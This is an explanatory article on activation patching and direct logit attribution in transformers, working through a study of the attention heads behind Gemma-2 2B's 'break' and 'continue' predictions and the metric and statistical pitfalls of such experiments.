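# Causal Involvement and Direct Token Selection in Activation Patching Studies

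## Logits, attention heads and activation patching

Activation patching is a technique for finding which internal parts of a neural network matter to a given output. A researcher runs a language model on one prompt, saves one of its internal numerical states (an activation), inserts that state into a run on a different prompt, and measures how the output changes. Researchers also call the technique causal tracing, interchange intervention or causal mediation analysis. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations of trained networks. Researchers often apply it to attention heads, the components of a transformer that carry information from one position in a text to another.

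A patching experiment can show that an attention head affects the next word without showing that the head picks that word. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Loop Control-Flow Generation* (2026) examined how Google's small open model Gemma-2 2B predicts the Python keywords "break" and "continue", and concluded that the heads it tested were "causally involved" but were not "direct keyword-selecting components". To understand that conclusion, readers need to know how a transformer computes scores for words, what a head adds to those scores, and what a patch measures.

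### From a running sum to a probability

A transformer cuts text into tokens (words, pieces of words, symbols) and replaces each token with a vector, its embedding. In Gemma-2 2B the vectors have 2,304 entries and the vocabulary has 256,128 tokens, according to the Gemma Team at Google DeepMind (2024), in *Gemma 2*. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers, 26 in this model, and each layer consists of an attention block and a feed-forward network, or MLP. Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, use the name residual stream for the vector that accumulates in this way. At the last position of the prompt, where the model predicts the next token, the final state of the stream is a plain sum:

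x = embedding + all attention-head outputs + all MLP outputs

A last matrix, the unembedding, holds one vector u(t) for every token t in the vocabulary. The dot product of x with u(t) is the token's logit, its raw score:

z(t) = x · u(t)

The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total S of all the exponentials:

P(t) = exp z(t) / S

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit has no absolute scale. Differences between logits do have a meaning. Take a target token a, the one whose prediction needs explaining, and a competing token b. Their logit difference is z(a) − z(b). Since log P(a) = z(a) − log S and log P(b) = z(b) − log S, the shared term drops out on subtraction:

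log P(a) − log P(b) = z(a) − z(b)

The left-hand side is the logarithm of P(a)/P(b), the odds of a against b. A logit difference of 2 therefore means the target is e² (about 7.4) times as probable as the competitor, and a difference of 0 means the two are equally probable.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used this measure on GPT-2 small, an older OpenAI model. The test sentences mention two people and stop just before the name of the one who receives something. In one of them, Mary and John visit a store and John hands over a drink, so the next word should be "Mary". Over 100,000 examples, the mean logit difference between the right name and the wrong one was 3.56, or odds of roughly 35 to 1. But the mean probability of the right name was only 49%, so much of the rest was presumably on words that were neither name. People like the logit difference because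 it compares only two tokens, but it can mislead because it leaves out all the others.

Another reason to work in logits rather than probabilities is that the residual stream is a sum, so a component can add a fixed amount to a logit whatever the other components are doing. The same addition can change the probability by very different amounts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that raising a logit by 2 may raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting level.

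Two steps complicate this arithmetic. Transformers normally divide the residual stream by a measure of its size just before the unembedding, so the x in the formula for z(t) is strictly the rescaled stream. Gemma-2 also compresses its final logits into the range from −30 to 30 with the function 30 · tanh(z/30). Raw logits of 20 and 15 become about 17.5 and 13.9, so a difference of 5 shrinks to 3.6. The log-odds identity still holds for the compressed logits, since the softmax receives those, but they are no longer simple projections of the stream. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compared Gemma-2 with and without this cap and found that the cap explains most, but not all, of the difference between Gemma-2 and other models in how well a linear approximation describes the last step.

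### What an attention head reads and writes

Gemma-2 2B has 208 attention heads, eight in each layer. A head reads from the residual stream by multiplying it with learned matrices and writes to it by adding a vector. At position i, a head computes the following:

The query matrix turns the stream at position i into a query vector. The key matrix turns the stream at i, and at every position before it, into key vectors. The head takes the dot product of the query with each key, scales it, and puts the results through a softmax, which yields attention weights A(i,j) that add up to 1 over the positions j. So far the head has settled only where its information will come from. A third matrix, V, turns the stream at each position into a value vector. The head averages the value vectors using the attention weights, and an output matrix, O, maps the average back to the full width of the stream:

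head output at i = O V [A(i,1) x(1) + A(i,2) x(2) + … + A(i,i) x(i)]

Elhage and colleagues stress that an attention head performs two separable operations. Queries and keys determine which positions the head reads from, while the value and output matrices determine what it adds to the residual stream. A head can therefore put nearly all of its attention on an earlier "continue" in a program and still write a vector that does not change the logit of "continue". This makes attention patterns alone poor evidence about which word a head promotes.

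An attention head can affect the prediction directly or through later layers. It adds a vector to the residual stream, and this vector may affect the logits directly through the unembedding. Later layers also read the stream, so the same vector may alter the queries, keys or values of a later head, or the activations of an MLP, and change what those components write.

Gemma-2 differs from the standard transformer in two ways that matter for crediting individual heads. Pairs of heads share their key and value matrices, so two heads in a pair can differ only in their query and output matrices. The model also normalises the output of each attention block before adding it to the residual stream. The size of one head's contribution therefore depends a little on the outputs of the other seven heads in its layer, which makes the heads' contributions slightly less separable than the sum suggests.

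### One patching run

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the basic procedure with two prompts. The clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in" (answer "Paris"), and the corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is in" (answer "Rome").

The researcher first runs the model on the clean prompt and saves the output of every head. A second run, on the corrupted prompt, gives the baseline logits. The third run repeats the second, except that the researcher replaces the output of the head under test with the vector saved from the clean run. The model then computes every later layer and the logits from the altered residual stream. The difference between these logits and the baseline is the effect of that one head. The researcher repeats the third run for each remaining head.

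The recomputation is easy to pass over, and a good deal hangs on it. Because later components respond to the altered stream, the patch measures the head's total effect, by every route to the output, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, note. (Path patching, a refinement, confines the altered output to chosen routes.)

Denoising puts clean activations into the corrupted run to test whether they are sufficient to restore the clean behaviour. Noising puts corrupted activations into the clean run to test whether the clean behaviour needs the original activations. Despite its name, noising need not involve random noise. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit to show that the two tests can disagree. In this circuit, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using one head and one later neuron. The head copies "Nobel"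 to the position of "Peace", and the neuron responds to the combination of the two words by raising the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Noising either the head or the neuron breaks the completion, so both look necessary. Denoising the neuron restores the completion, but denoising the head does not, because the neuron still lacks the word "Peace". The head is therefore important to the completion even though it only supplies part of the input to the neuron that raises the logit of "Prize".

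Patching also detects only components whose activations differ between the two prompts. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" picks out the components that handle the landmark, while patching between the Colosseum sentence and its Italian version picks out those that handle the language. The results also depend on how the prompt is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda compared two methods, swapping the key words for similar ones and adding random noise to the key words' embeddings. When they patched groups of MLPs in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts, the peak effect was two to five times as high with random noise as with word-swapping. They recommend word-swapping because it keeps the corrupted prompt an ordinary sentence.

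To put results on a common scale, researchers express a denoising effect as gap recovery, the share of the distance between the corrupted and the clean logit difference that the patch restores:

gap recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

In an invented example, the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" is 4 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run, and patching one head brings it to −0.5. Gap recovery is (−0.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 1.5/6, or 25%. The model's answer has not changed, since "Rome" is still about 1.6 times as probable as "Paris", but the patch has closed a quarter of the gap. A value of 0 means no movement and 1 means full restoration. Values can also fall outside that range. For example, a patch that pushes the logit difference further from its clean level gives a negative value. When the clean and corrupted logit differences are close, the denominator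 is small and the percentage becomes unstable.

### Direct logit attribution

Patching every head takes many runs. Direct logit attribution (DLA) offers a cheaper estimate from one. Since the final stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, the logit of a token splits into one term per component, and a head's term is the dot product of its output h, at the last position, with the token's unembedding vector. For a contest between two tokens, one projects on the difference of their vectors:

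DLA = h · (u(a) − u(b))

*Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) describes this difference vector as the axis along which the model must distinguish the two tokens. As a two-dimensional example, let u(continue) = (2, 1) and u(break) = (2, −1), so their difference is (0, 2). A head that writes (3, 0.5) adds 6.5 to the logit of "continue" and 5.5 to the logit of "break", so its DLA for the pair is 1. A head that writes (3, 0) adds 6 to both, so its DLA is 0. The second head may make a loop keyword much more likely, but it contributes nothing to the choice between these two.

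*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) further splits each head's term by the prompt position the information came from, and notes that the sum ignores layer normalisation. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much error this omission causes in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025). They subtracted each head's output from the final stream of GPT-2 small, let the normalisation readjust, and compared the change in the correct token's logit with the DLA estimate, which holds the normalisation fixed. The average error was about 49% of the average size of the true direct effect. In a version of the model that they had retrained to work without layer normalisation, the error was zero. Their figure concerns single logits, and part of such an error may cancel in a difference between two, but ranking heads by DLA still relies on estimates.

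Even an exact DLA would measure something different from patching, because DLA calculates a head's contribution from a completed run, while patching changes the run. If a head adds 2 to the logit difference on the clean prompt and writes exactly the same vector on the corrupted one, its DLA is 2, which may rank it near the top, but its patching effect is zero because the patch replaces the vector with an identical one. Conversely, a head whose output is perpendicular to the difference vector has a DLA of zero, but patching it may change the model's output considerably through later heads that read what it wrote.

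### What it would mean for a head to select a token

To select ordinarily means to pick one thing out of several, so saying that an attention head selects a token claims more than that the head influences the output. A patching effect establishes only influence. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) describes the method as locating components that "directly or indirectly affect the output". In *Attribution Patching*, Neel Nanda makes a related point using a pair of sentences about John and Mary. The patches trace where information about the repeated name travels, but they don't show what the model computes from it.

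The logit difference is also ambiguous, because it rises just as much when the competitor's logit falls as when the target's logit rises. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch that only damages the model, flattening its output, can look like a success, because the corrupted run tends to favour the competitor and the damage mostly affects the competitor's logit. A head could therefore show a fair amount of gap recovery for "continue" without raising the logit for "continue" at all.

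In the working definition used here, a selecting head is one whose own output favours the target token over its alternatives when the context calls for it. This excludes a head that acts only by influencing later heads, one that raises every loop keyword equally, and one that favours "continue" in any program. The definition is disputed, partly because the prediction comes from a sum over hundreds of components, and it is unclear how much of that sum one head must supply before the choice counts as its own.

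## The break and continue experiment in Gemma-2 2B

In a Python loop, "break" ends the loop and "continue" skips to the next iteration. Both are complete statements allowed only inside loops, and they often appear in the same place under an "if", so a model can rarely predict the right one from grammar alone. It has to infer what the programmer is trying to do. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Loop Control-Flow Generation*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), tries to identify the attention heads responsible for this prediction in Gemma-2 2B.

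The researchers ranked heads by DLA, then patched the top five together and measured gap recovery over 100 randomly paired prompts. For "break", the five heads recovered 25.4% of the gap (95% confidence interval 15.3% to 34.1%). For "continue", the analogous patch changed the logit difference only slightly, and gap recovery was statistically indistinguishable from zero. That slight change came from the logit of the competing token, "break", not from suppression of "continue".

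The researchers deny that the heads select the keyword directly. They also conclude that the two predictions "rely on qualitatively different internal mechanisms", even though the keywords are very similar in syntax. They describe the "break" heads as a "localized, distributed circuit", presumably because it includes only five of the model's 208 heads and no single head accounts for the whole effect.

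No full paper appears to be public, and the abstract omits much of what a reader would need to check these conclusions:

- The direction of the patch. "Recovers" suggests denoising, but the suppression of "continue" is what one would look for after noising.
- The estimate for "continue" and its confidence interval.
- How the researchers computed DLA: on which prompts, for one token or for the difference between two, and with what treatment of the final normalisation and the cap on the logits.
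- Whether "continue" had its own top five heads or shared those of "break".
- Whether they patched any control heads, such as five random ones.
- The prompts themselves, and how large the gaps between them were.

The published evidence against keyword selection is also stronger for the "continue" heads than for the "break" heads. The abstract reports the two logits separately only for "continue". For "break", it gives only a 25.4% recovery, which could come from heads that write "break" into the output, lower the "continue" logit, or influence other heads.

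### How a head can rank high and have no effect

The null result for "continue" looks odd at first, since DLA had put these heads at the top of the list. But DLA and patching measure different quantities, and the gap between them is simple to work out. Under denoising, the residual stream at the last position loses a head's corrupted output and gains its clean one. The direct part of the effect is the change in the head's output, projected on the difference between the two unembedding vectors:

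direct effect = (h_clean − h_corrupted) · (u(a) − u(b))

Without the final normalisation and the cap, this expands to the head's DLA on the clean prompt minus its DLA on the corrupted prompt. A ranking by clean-prompt DLA uses only the first term.

Three invented heads show how much the two measures can differ. All the numbers compare "continue" with "break", using a clean prompt where "continue" is correct and a corrupted prompt where "break" is correct.

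| Head | DLA, clean prompt | DLA, corrupted prompt | Direct effect of the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: favours "continue" everywhere | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| B: favours whichever keyword fits | 0.6 | −0.6 | 1.2 |
| C: raises both keywords by 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

DLA ranks A above B, but patching ranks B far above A. B is the head that responds to the context, so it comes much closer to the working definition of a selecting head, while A might only reflect which keyword was more common in the training data. Neither measure detects C, even if C is a large part of why the model predicts a loop keyword.

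The logit difference in each run is a sum over components, so the gap between the runs is the sum of each component's clean DLA minus its corrupted DLA. Whatever a component contributes equally to both prompts cancels. If the gap is 3, the direct part of gap recovery is about 3% for A and 40% for B. Ranking heads by the difference in their DLA between the two prompts would therefore predict the outcome of a patch better than ranking them by clean DLA alone. If the researchers ranked heads on clean prompts alone, the null result for "continue" may mean only that their top five were heads like A, and that heads like B ranked too low to be tested.

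Some contributions in Gemma-2 2B are shared by the two keywords. Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of features (directions in a model's activations that a second network is trained to find), lists a feature in the residual stream at layer 23 that promotes "continue" with a weight of 1.32, "if" with 0.91 and "break" with 0.87. The feature therefore promotes both keywords, favouring "continue" over "break" by only 0.45. It belongs to the whole residual stream, so it does not show what any one head writes. It also promotes "continued" and "continuing", which suggests that it may have as much to do with the English verb as with Python.

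The abstract does not specify whether each corrupted prompt has the opposite keyword as its correct answer. If it does, the same five heads, on the same pairs, should show the same direct gap recovery for either keyword, apart from the effects of the final normalisation and the cap. In a pair with one "break" prompt and one "continue" prompt, denoising for "break" puts activations from the "break" prompt into the "continue" run, and denoising for "continue" does the reverse. Reversing the patch flips the sign of the change in each head's output, but exchanging the target and the competitor also flips the sign of the logit difference, so the two flips cancel. The gap is also the same in both cases.

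Something else would then have to explain why recovery was 25.4% for one keyword and roughly zero for the other. The two tests may have used different heads or prompts, or later components may have reacted differently in the two runs. Only a different reaction in later components would show directly that Gemma-2 2B handles the same choice by different means in the two directions. Different heads or prompts could produce the contrast merely because the DLA ranking worked well for "break" and badly for "continue".

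All of this concerns direct effects. Head A could still have a large total effect through later heads.

### What a pair of loop prompts varies

Because patching finds only components whose activations differ between the two prompts, the choice of pair decides which heads can show up at all. Here is an invented clean prompt for "continue":

```
for n in numbers:
    if n < 0:
        # ignore this value
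```

The corrupted version might have the comment "# stop at this value". The two prompts differ almost only in the programmer's intention. Both are Python code inside a loop and a condition, and both end where an indented statement should come next. A head that detects the loop writes nearly the same vector in both runs, so patching it changes little, even though the model might not predict either keyword without that head.

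To find the loop-detecting heads, a researcher could replace the first line with one that opens an ordinary function, where neither keyword is legal. Both logits should then fall together, so the logit difference between "break" and "continue" would be a poor measure. It would make more sense to compare "continue" with a word such as "return". Zhang and Nanda defend leaving out such general components. In their example, a head that raises the logits of all names is important, but it should not count as part of the mechanism that chooses between two names. That is reasonable if the question is which head selects the keyword. But the 25.4% recovery therefore measures the five heads' share of the choice between "break" and "continue", not how much they contribute to detecting loops.

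The choice of corrupted prompt can even cause patching to miss heads that write the answer. Zhang and Nanda showed this in GPT-2 small with the Mary-and-John sentences. Earlier work had identified three "name mover" heads that copy the right name into the output. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second mention of the giver, so that Mary hands over the drink, patching single heads and measuring the logit difference picked out only one of the three. When they instead replaced the two names in the opening clause with random ones and left the second mention alone, the same measure picked out all three, along with two heads that work against the right name, and no others. They suggest that the first corruption traces which person is the recipient, or where that name stands in the sentence, while the second traces the names themselves.

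So a small patching effect under one kind of corruption is weak evidence that a head does not write the target token. For the loop keywords, corrupting the comment, the "if" condition, or the code earlier in the loop might each reveal effects from different heads, so a null result for "continue" under one corruption does not rule out an effect under another.

Random pairing adds another complication. The abstract describes the prompts as "random-paired" without explaining the procedure. If the researchers drew the two prompts in each pair independently from a pool, the prompts could differ in variable names, length, indentation depth, and loop type, as well as in the keyword they call for. Patching a head would then transfer all these differences, and the head's clean output might be of little use to later layers that are processing a different program. Averaging over 100 pairs helps because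 differences unrelated to the keyword should tend to cancel, and a result that holds across such varied prompts is less likely to depend on one template. But the varied prompts also increase the variation between pairs, which widens the confidence interval.

Heimersheim and Nanda advise using narrow variations to explore what each component tracks, and wide ones to confirm a mechanism already proposed. They add that narrow variations raise the sensitivity of denoising, which is typically low, and reduce that of noising, which is typically high. The keyword study's missing patch direction matters partly because of this difference. If the study used denoising on loosely matched pairs, it could easily miss small effects. If it used noising on such pairs, some of the 25.4% might reflect general disruption.

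Zhang and Nanda found earlier evidence that the choice of corruption changes the result when they compared token replacement (word-swapping) with Gaussian (random) noise. Their findings for attention heads are more relevant to the keyword study than their findings for MLPs. On the Mary-and-John sentences, the two methods flagged different sets of heads under every metric Zhang and Nanda used. They traced part of the disagreement to the name movers, heads that put 0.58 of their attention on the recipient's name in clean sentences. Swapping the names preserved this pattern with the roles exchanged, whereas noise left the attention split between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the earlier heads that steer the name movers fully recovered the logit difference after a swap (1.04, where 1 is full recovery) but recovered only about half of it after noise (0.49). Noise had apparently damaged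 the mechanism as well as removing the information.

Their test on Python code is the closest to the keyword task. A small four-layer model had to complete a function's documentation with the name of the next parameter. Using logit difference as the metric, they found four helpful heads at the last position when they swapped words. When they added noise, they found seven helpful heads and four that worked against the right answer. Only three helpful heads were found with both methods. Two of those three appeared under every combination of corruption method and metric, and earlier work had found that these two directly move the parameter's name to the output.

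Noise exaggerates some results but not all. On addition and subtraction in the larger model GPT-J, replacing the numbers gave results up to four times as sharp as noise did, the opposite of what Zhang and Nanda had found for facts in GPT-2 XL. The keyword study paired actual prompts, so it probably avoided the damage that noise causes. Even so, a list of important heads is specific to both the model and the corruption method.

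### What 25.4% leaves open

Taken at face value, a recovery of 25.4% leaves about three quarters of the gap after the patch. The model's 203 other heads and 26 MLPs could account for the rest. Subtraction does not give their share, because components interact and those that work against the target can push the recovery of the others above 100%.

Another task in the same model gives a rough idea of how many heads might be involved. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used path patching to find the heads in Gemma-2 2B that handle "put" operations in an entity-tracking task. The researchers first selected four groups of 14, 2, 10 and 7 heads, but these did not reproduce the model's performance well enough. They added heads until they reached 90%, which took groups of 16, 4, 12 and 9. On a related task, the selected heads did better than the whole model, which suggests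 that some of the omitted heads were suppressing the right answer. The keyword study used a different task and measure, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, if a fairly simple prediction can take around forty heads, recovering a quarter of the gap with five is respectable.

The five-head result would be more convincing with a control, but the abstract does not mention one. If all 208 heads together accounted for the whole gap and their effects simply added up, five random heads would recover 2.4% on average, far below the interval for "break". Random heads from early layers are easy to beat, though, so a fairer test would use five random heads from the same layers as the chosen ones.

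The confidence interval reflects the uncertainty from testing a limited sample of prompts. If the experiment were repeated many times with new samples of 100 pairs, about 95% of the intervals computed this way should contain the true average. Since the interval from 15.3% to 34.1% excludes zero, it is good evidence that these heads have some effect on the "break" prediction under this procedure. The interval does not account for how the result might change with a different model, corruption, or rule for picking heads. If the researchers ranked the heads on the same 100 pairs they used for patching, some heads may have made the top five partly by luck, and the 25.4% would be somewhat too high.

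An interval for an average also doesn't directly show how much individual pairs vary. If 25.4% is the plain average of 100 independent percentages, the interval's width of 18.8 points implies a standard error of about 4.8 points and a standard deviation among the pairs of about 48 points (4.8 times the square root of 100). If the percentages also followed a bell curve, the patch would have moved the logit difference in the wrong direction in roughly three pairs out of ten. A head that favours the right keyword when the context calls for it should do better than that. These assumptions can't be checked from the abstract, but a histogram of the 100 results would show how many pairs moved in the wrong direction.

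The result for "continue" is harder to interpret because an estimate "indistinguishable from zero" may be precise or imprecise. An interval from −2% to 3% would almost rule out an important effect, while one from −15% to 25% would be compatible with a recovery nearly as large as the one for "break". If the standard error for "continue" were also 4.8 points, a true recovery of 5% would be statistically significant in fewer than one in five repetitions of the experiment. The average could also be near zero because effects cancel, as when one of the five heads adds 0.5 to the logit difference and another subtracts 0.5, or when the patch helps on half the pairs and hurts on the rest.

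The missing interval also affects the claim about different mechanisms. Two results may not differ significantly from each other even if one differs significantly from zero and the other does not. Suppose that the recovery for "continue" was 5%, so that the difference between the keywords was 20.4 points. With a standard error of 4.8 points on both estimates, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 7 to 34 points, which is clear evidence of a difference. If the standard error for "continue" were 12 points, the interval would run from about −5 to 46, and the data would be compatible with no difference. Even a well-established difference in recovery would show only that the five heads matter more for one keyword than for the other, which is not enough to establish that the mechanisms differ.

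Small gaps, which make a single recovery unstable, can also distort an average. Suppose the patch moves the logit difference by 1 for a pair of prompts with a gap of 5, and by −0.2 for a pair with a gap of 0.2. The recoveries are 20% and −100%, and their mean is −40%. Dividing the total movement (0.8) by the total gap (5.2) instead gives about 15%. The patch therefore looks harmful or helpful depending on whether we average before or after dividing. The mean of the ratios gives both pairs equal weight, although the movement of −0.2 in the pair with the tiny gap may be little more than noise.

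Zhang and Nanda encountered a similar problem in the arithmetic experiments. They tried a metric from earlier work that divides by the probability of the right answer in the corrupted run. Replacing the numbers in the sum usually made that probability tiny, so the division magnified the differences between layers into an extremely sharp peak. Plain probability and logit difference do not involve that division.

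Random pairing makes small gaps more likely, because the model may respond similarly to two prompts drawn at random. The gap can even be negative if Gemma-2 2B favours "continue" more strongly on the corrupted prompt than on the clean one, and a patch that helps "continue" then counts as a negative recovery. Researchers can guard against this by discarding prompts that the model gets wrong, as Zhang and Nanda did for arithmetic, but the result then holds only for prompts on which the model succeeds. The abstract does not mention any such filter, or whether 25.4% is a mean of ratios or a ratio of means. If the model separates the keywords less sharply on the "continue" prompts, small denominators alone could have made the "continue" estimate too noisy to distinguish from zero. Measuring the average change in each keyword's logit, in raw units, would avoid this problem.

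## Separating the target's logit from the competitor's

A logit difference has two terms, so a patch can change it by moving either one. Suppose a researcher patches one head in the corrupted run, and write Δz(t) for the resulting change in the logit of token t. For a target a and a competitor b, subtract the corrupted logit difference from the patched one and regroup the terms:

[z_patched(a) − z_patched(b)] − [z_corrupted(a) − z_corrupted(b)] = Δz(a) − Δz(b)

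Gap recovery is the change in the target's logit minus the change in the competitor's, divided by the gap between the clean and corrupted logit differences. Different pairs of changes therefore give the same recovery if the difference between the two changes is the same. The measure is still standard, and *Beyond Patching* (2026) calls this gap the "canonical" statistic for circuit analysis in the style of the Mary-and-John work.

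### Four patches with the same recovery

In an invented example, a model's vocabulary has three tokens: "continue", "break", and "other", which stands for anything else the model might write. Their logits are 2, 4 and 3 on the corrupted prompt, and 5, 2 and 3 on the clean prompt. The logit difference between "continue" and "break" is therefore −2 in the corrupted run and 3 in the clean run, a gap of 5. The increase in the logit for "continue" accounts for 3 of those 5 units, and the decrease in the logit for "break" accounts for the other 2.

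Each of the four patches below raises the logit difference by 1.25, from −2 to −0.75, which is a gap recovery of 25%.

| Run | Logits: continue, break, other | P(continue) | P(break) | P(other) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted, no patch | 2, 4, 3 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| Patch A raises "continue" | 3.25, 4, 3 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Patch B lowers "break" | 2, 2.75, 3 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Patch C raises both, "continue" more | 4, 4.75, 3 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
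| Patch D lowers both, "break" more | 1.25, 2, 3 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| Clean | 5, 2, 3 | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

The odds of "continue" against "break" end up the same in all four cases, at 0.47 to 1, but the probability of "continue" ranges from 0.11 to 0.29. Under patches B and D, the most probable token is now "other", so the model would write neither keyword.

Patch B is a hypothetical example that parallels the "continue" result in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Loop Control-Flow Generation*, where the small change came from the "break" logit. A head that acts this way favours "continue" over "break" but not over other tokens, so it does not meet the working definition of a selecting head.

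Suppressing the competitor can also raise the target's probability only so far, a limit that the logit difference does not reflect. If a patch kept lowering the "break" logit, gap recovery would grow without limit, but the probability of "continue" would never exceed 0.27, because the rest would go to "other".

Real outputs have many more competitors. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a notebook for a software library that gives access to a model's activations, runs GPT-2 small on a sentence in which John gives a bottle of milk to someone. The model's four most probable next tokens are "Mary" (70.1%), "the" (4.7%), "John" (4.5%) and "them" (4.1%). From there, raising the "Mary" logit by 2 would take the probability of "Mary" to about 95%, while lowering the "John" logit by 2 would take it to about 73%. Either change would increase the logit difference between the names by 2.

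### Why a single logit needs a reference

Researchers should report Δz(a) and Δz(b) separately, but a single logit has no absolute scale. For example, logits of 12, 14 and 13 give the same probabilities as 2, 4 and 3.

This makes the claim "the patch raised the target" less definite than it seems. Patch A leaves the logits at 3.25, 4 and 3. A patch that left "continue" alone and lowered both "break" and "other" by 1.25 would give 2, 2.75 and 1.75. Each is 1.25 below its value under patch A, so the output probabilities are identical. Raising one token's logit therefore has the same effect on the output as lowering all the others by the same amount. Patches A and B differ in where they leave "other" relative to the two keywords. Separating the target's change from the competitor's therefore always requires a third reference point, and the remedies differ in what they use for it.

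One option is to subtract the average logit over the whole vocabulary from every logit. Because logits are projections onto the unembedding vectors, subtracting the average unembedding vector ū from each vector u(t) has the same effect. A head's contribution to a token becomes h · (u(t) − ū), which removes anything the head adds equally to every token. According to the documentation for TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer* class, the purpose of centring is to make people less likely to be misled by components that add something to every logit. Centring changes the logits but not the log-probabilities.

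Heimersheim and Nanda recommend centring for the same reason and mention that TransformerLens does it by default. The current version, TransformerLens 3, instead keeps a model's raw weights unless the user switches on a compatibility mode, so two researchers who use different versions could report different single-logit changes for the same patch. Gemma-2 caps its logits, so a constant added before the cap does not cancel, and the mean has to be subtracted after the cap.

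The vocabulary mean gives every token's logit the same weight, however improbable the token. In the middle of a Python loop, nearly all of Gemma-2's 256,128 tokens have a probability close to zero. If a patch lowered the logits of 100,000 of these tokens by 1 each, the mean would fall by 0.39 and the centred logit of "continue" would rise by 0.39. What the model would write would barely change.

**Log-probability.** The log-probability of the target, log P(a) = z(a) − log S, has no arbitrary baseline, because a constant added to every logit cancels out. It is also the quantity that training optimises. However, it depends on the competitor's logit through S. Under patch A the log-probability of "continue" rises by 1.05, and under patch B it rises by 0.64, although patch B does not change the "continue" logit. A patch that only raised the "continue" logit from 2 to about 2.74 would also increase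 the log-probability by 0.64, so this measure alone cannot distinguish that patch from patch B.

Heimersheim and Nanda call this inhibition and list it as one of three flaws in using log-probability as a metric. They suggest tracking promotion and suppression separately because the two likely have different mechanisms. Another flaw is that log-probability rises when a patch lifts both candidates together, as patch C does. The third is saturation. Raising the logit of "continue" by 1.25 adds 1.05 to its log-probability in the corrupted run but only 0.12 in the clean run, where "continue" already has 84% probability.

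Another option is to split the logit difference into two log-probabilities, since Δ log P(a) − Δ log P(b) equals Δz(a) − Δz(b). For patch A, the split is +1.05 for "continue" and −0.20 for "break". For patch B, it is +0.64 and −0.61, which attributes about half of the effect to a token whose logit the patch did not change.

**Probability-weighted centring.** A more elaborate method comes from Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, who needed to compare the effects of disabling heads in order to find backups. They take the vector v of all the logit changes and subtract its average, weighting each token by its probability in the intact model. Improbable tokens then hardly count, which removes the problem with the plain vocabulary mean. Next they multiply each centred change by the square root of the token's probability, square the results and add them up:

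E(v) = Σ p(t) · (v(t) − v̄)², where v̄ = Σ p(t) · v(t)

This is the variance of the logit changes under the model's own probabilities. It is zero when every logit shifts by the same amount. For small changes, half of E(v) approximates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the output distributions before and after the change. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Gong and colleagues always use the intact model's probabilities so that they measure every effect on the same scale.

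That works well for measuring how much the output moved, but much less well for showing which token moved. In the three-token example, weighting by the corrupted run's probabilities gives patch B centred changes of +0.83 for "continue", −0.42 for "break" and +0.83 for "other". Weighting by the clean run's probabilities gives patch A +0.20 for "continue" and −1.05 for each of the other two, so it looks like a patch that suppresses everything except the target. This happens because "continue" has 84% of the probability in the clean run, so the weighted average being subtracted is mostly its own change. E(v) also depends on which run's probabilities are used. It is 0.13 for patch A and 0.35 for patch B with the corrupted probabilities, but 0.21 and 0.06 with the clean ones.

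For small changes, v(t) − v̄ is the change in the log-probability of t, so it has the same ambiguity as log-probability. Gong and colleagues designed the score to be unsigned and to need no target token, so it would be unfair to criticize it because it can't be used to answer a question about one.

The remaining option is to measure the keywords against control tokens, which the patch should not affect. In the three-token example, "other" can serve as the control. Relative to "other", patch A raises "continue" by 1.25 and leaves "break" unchanged, while patch B lowers "break" by 1.25 and leaves "continue" unchanged.

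| Measured change for "continue" | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | +1.05 | +0.64 |
| Logit minus vocabulary mean | +0.83 | +0.42 |
| Logit minus weighted mean (corrupted probabilities) | +1.14 | +0.83 |
| Logit minus the control token | +1.25 | 0 |

(With three tokens the vocabulary mean does badly because "break" is a third of the vocabulary. In Gemma-2, moving one logit by 1.25 would shift the mean by about 0.000005, and the second row would come out almost the same as the last.)

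Two sets of controls would make sense for the loop prompts. The first set contains words such as "pass", "return" and "print", which can open a statement in the same place as the loop keywords. If their logits rise along with that of "continue", the patch has probably made statements in general more likely, and the effect has little to do with loops. The second set contains words such as "Tuesday", which don't belong there. If their logits rise too, the patch has merely shifted the baseline. Tokens like "continued" make poor controls because their unembedding vectors probably overlap with that of "continue".

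Choosing control tokens requires judgement, and a researcher who chooses them after seeing the results can get almost any answer. A single control's logit can also change for unrelated reasons. It is better to choose a few dozen controls beforehand and report how much their logits vary.

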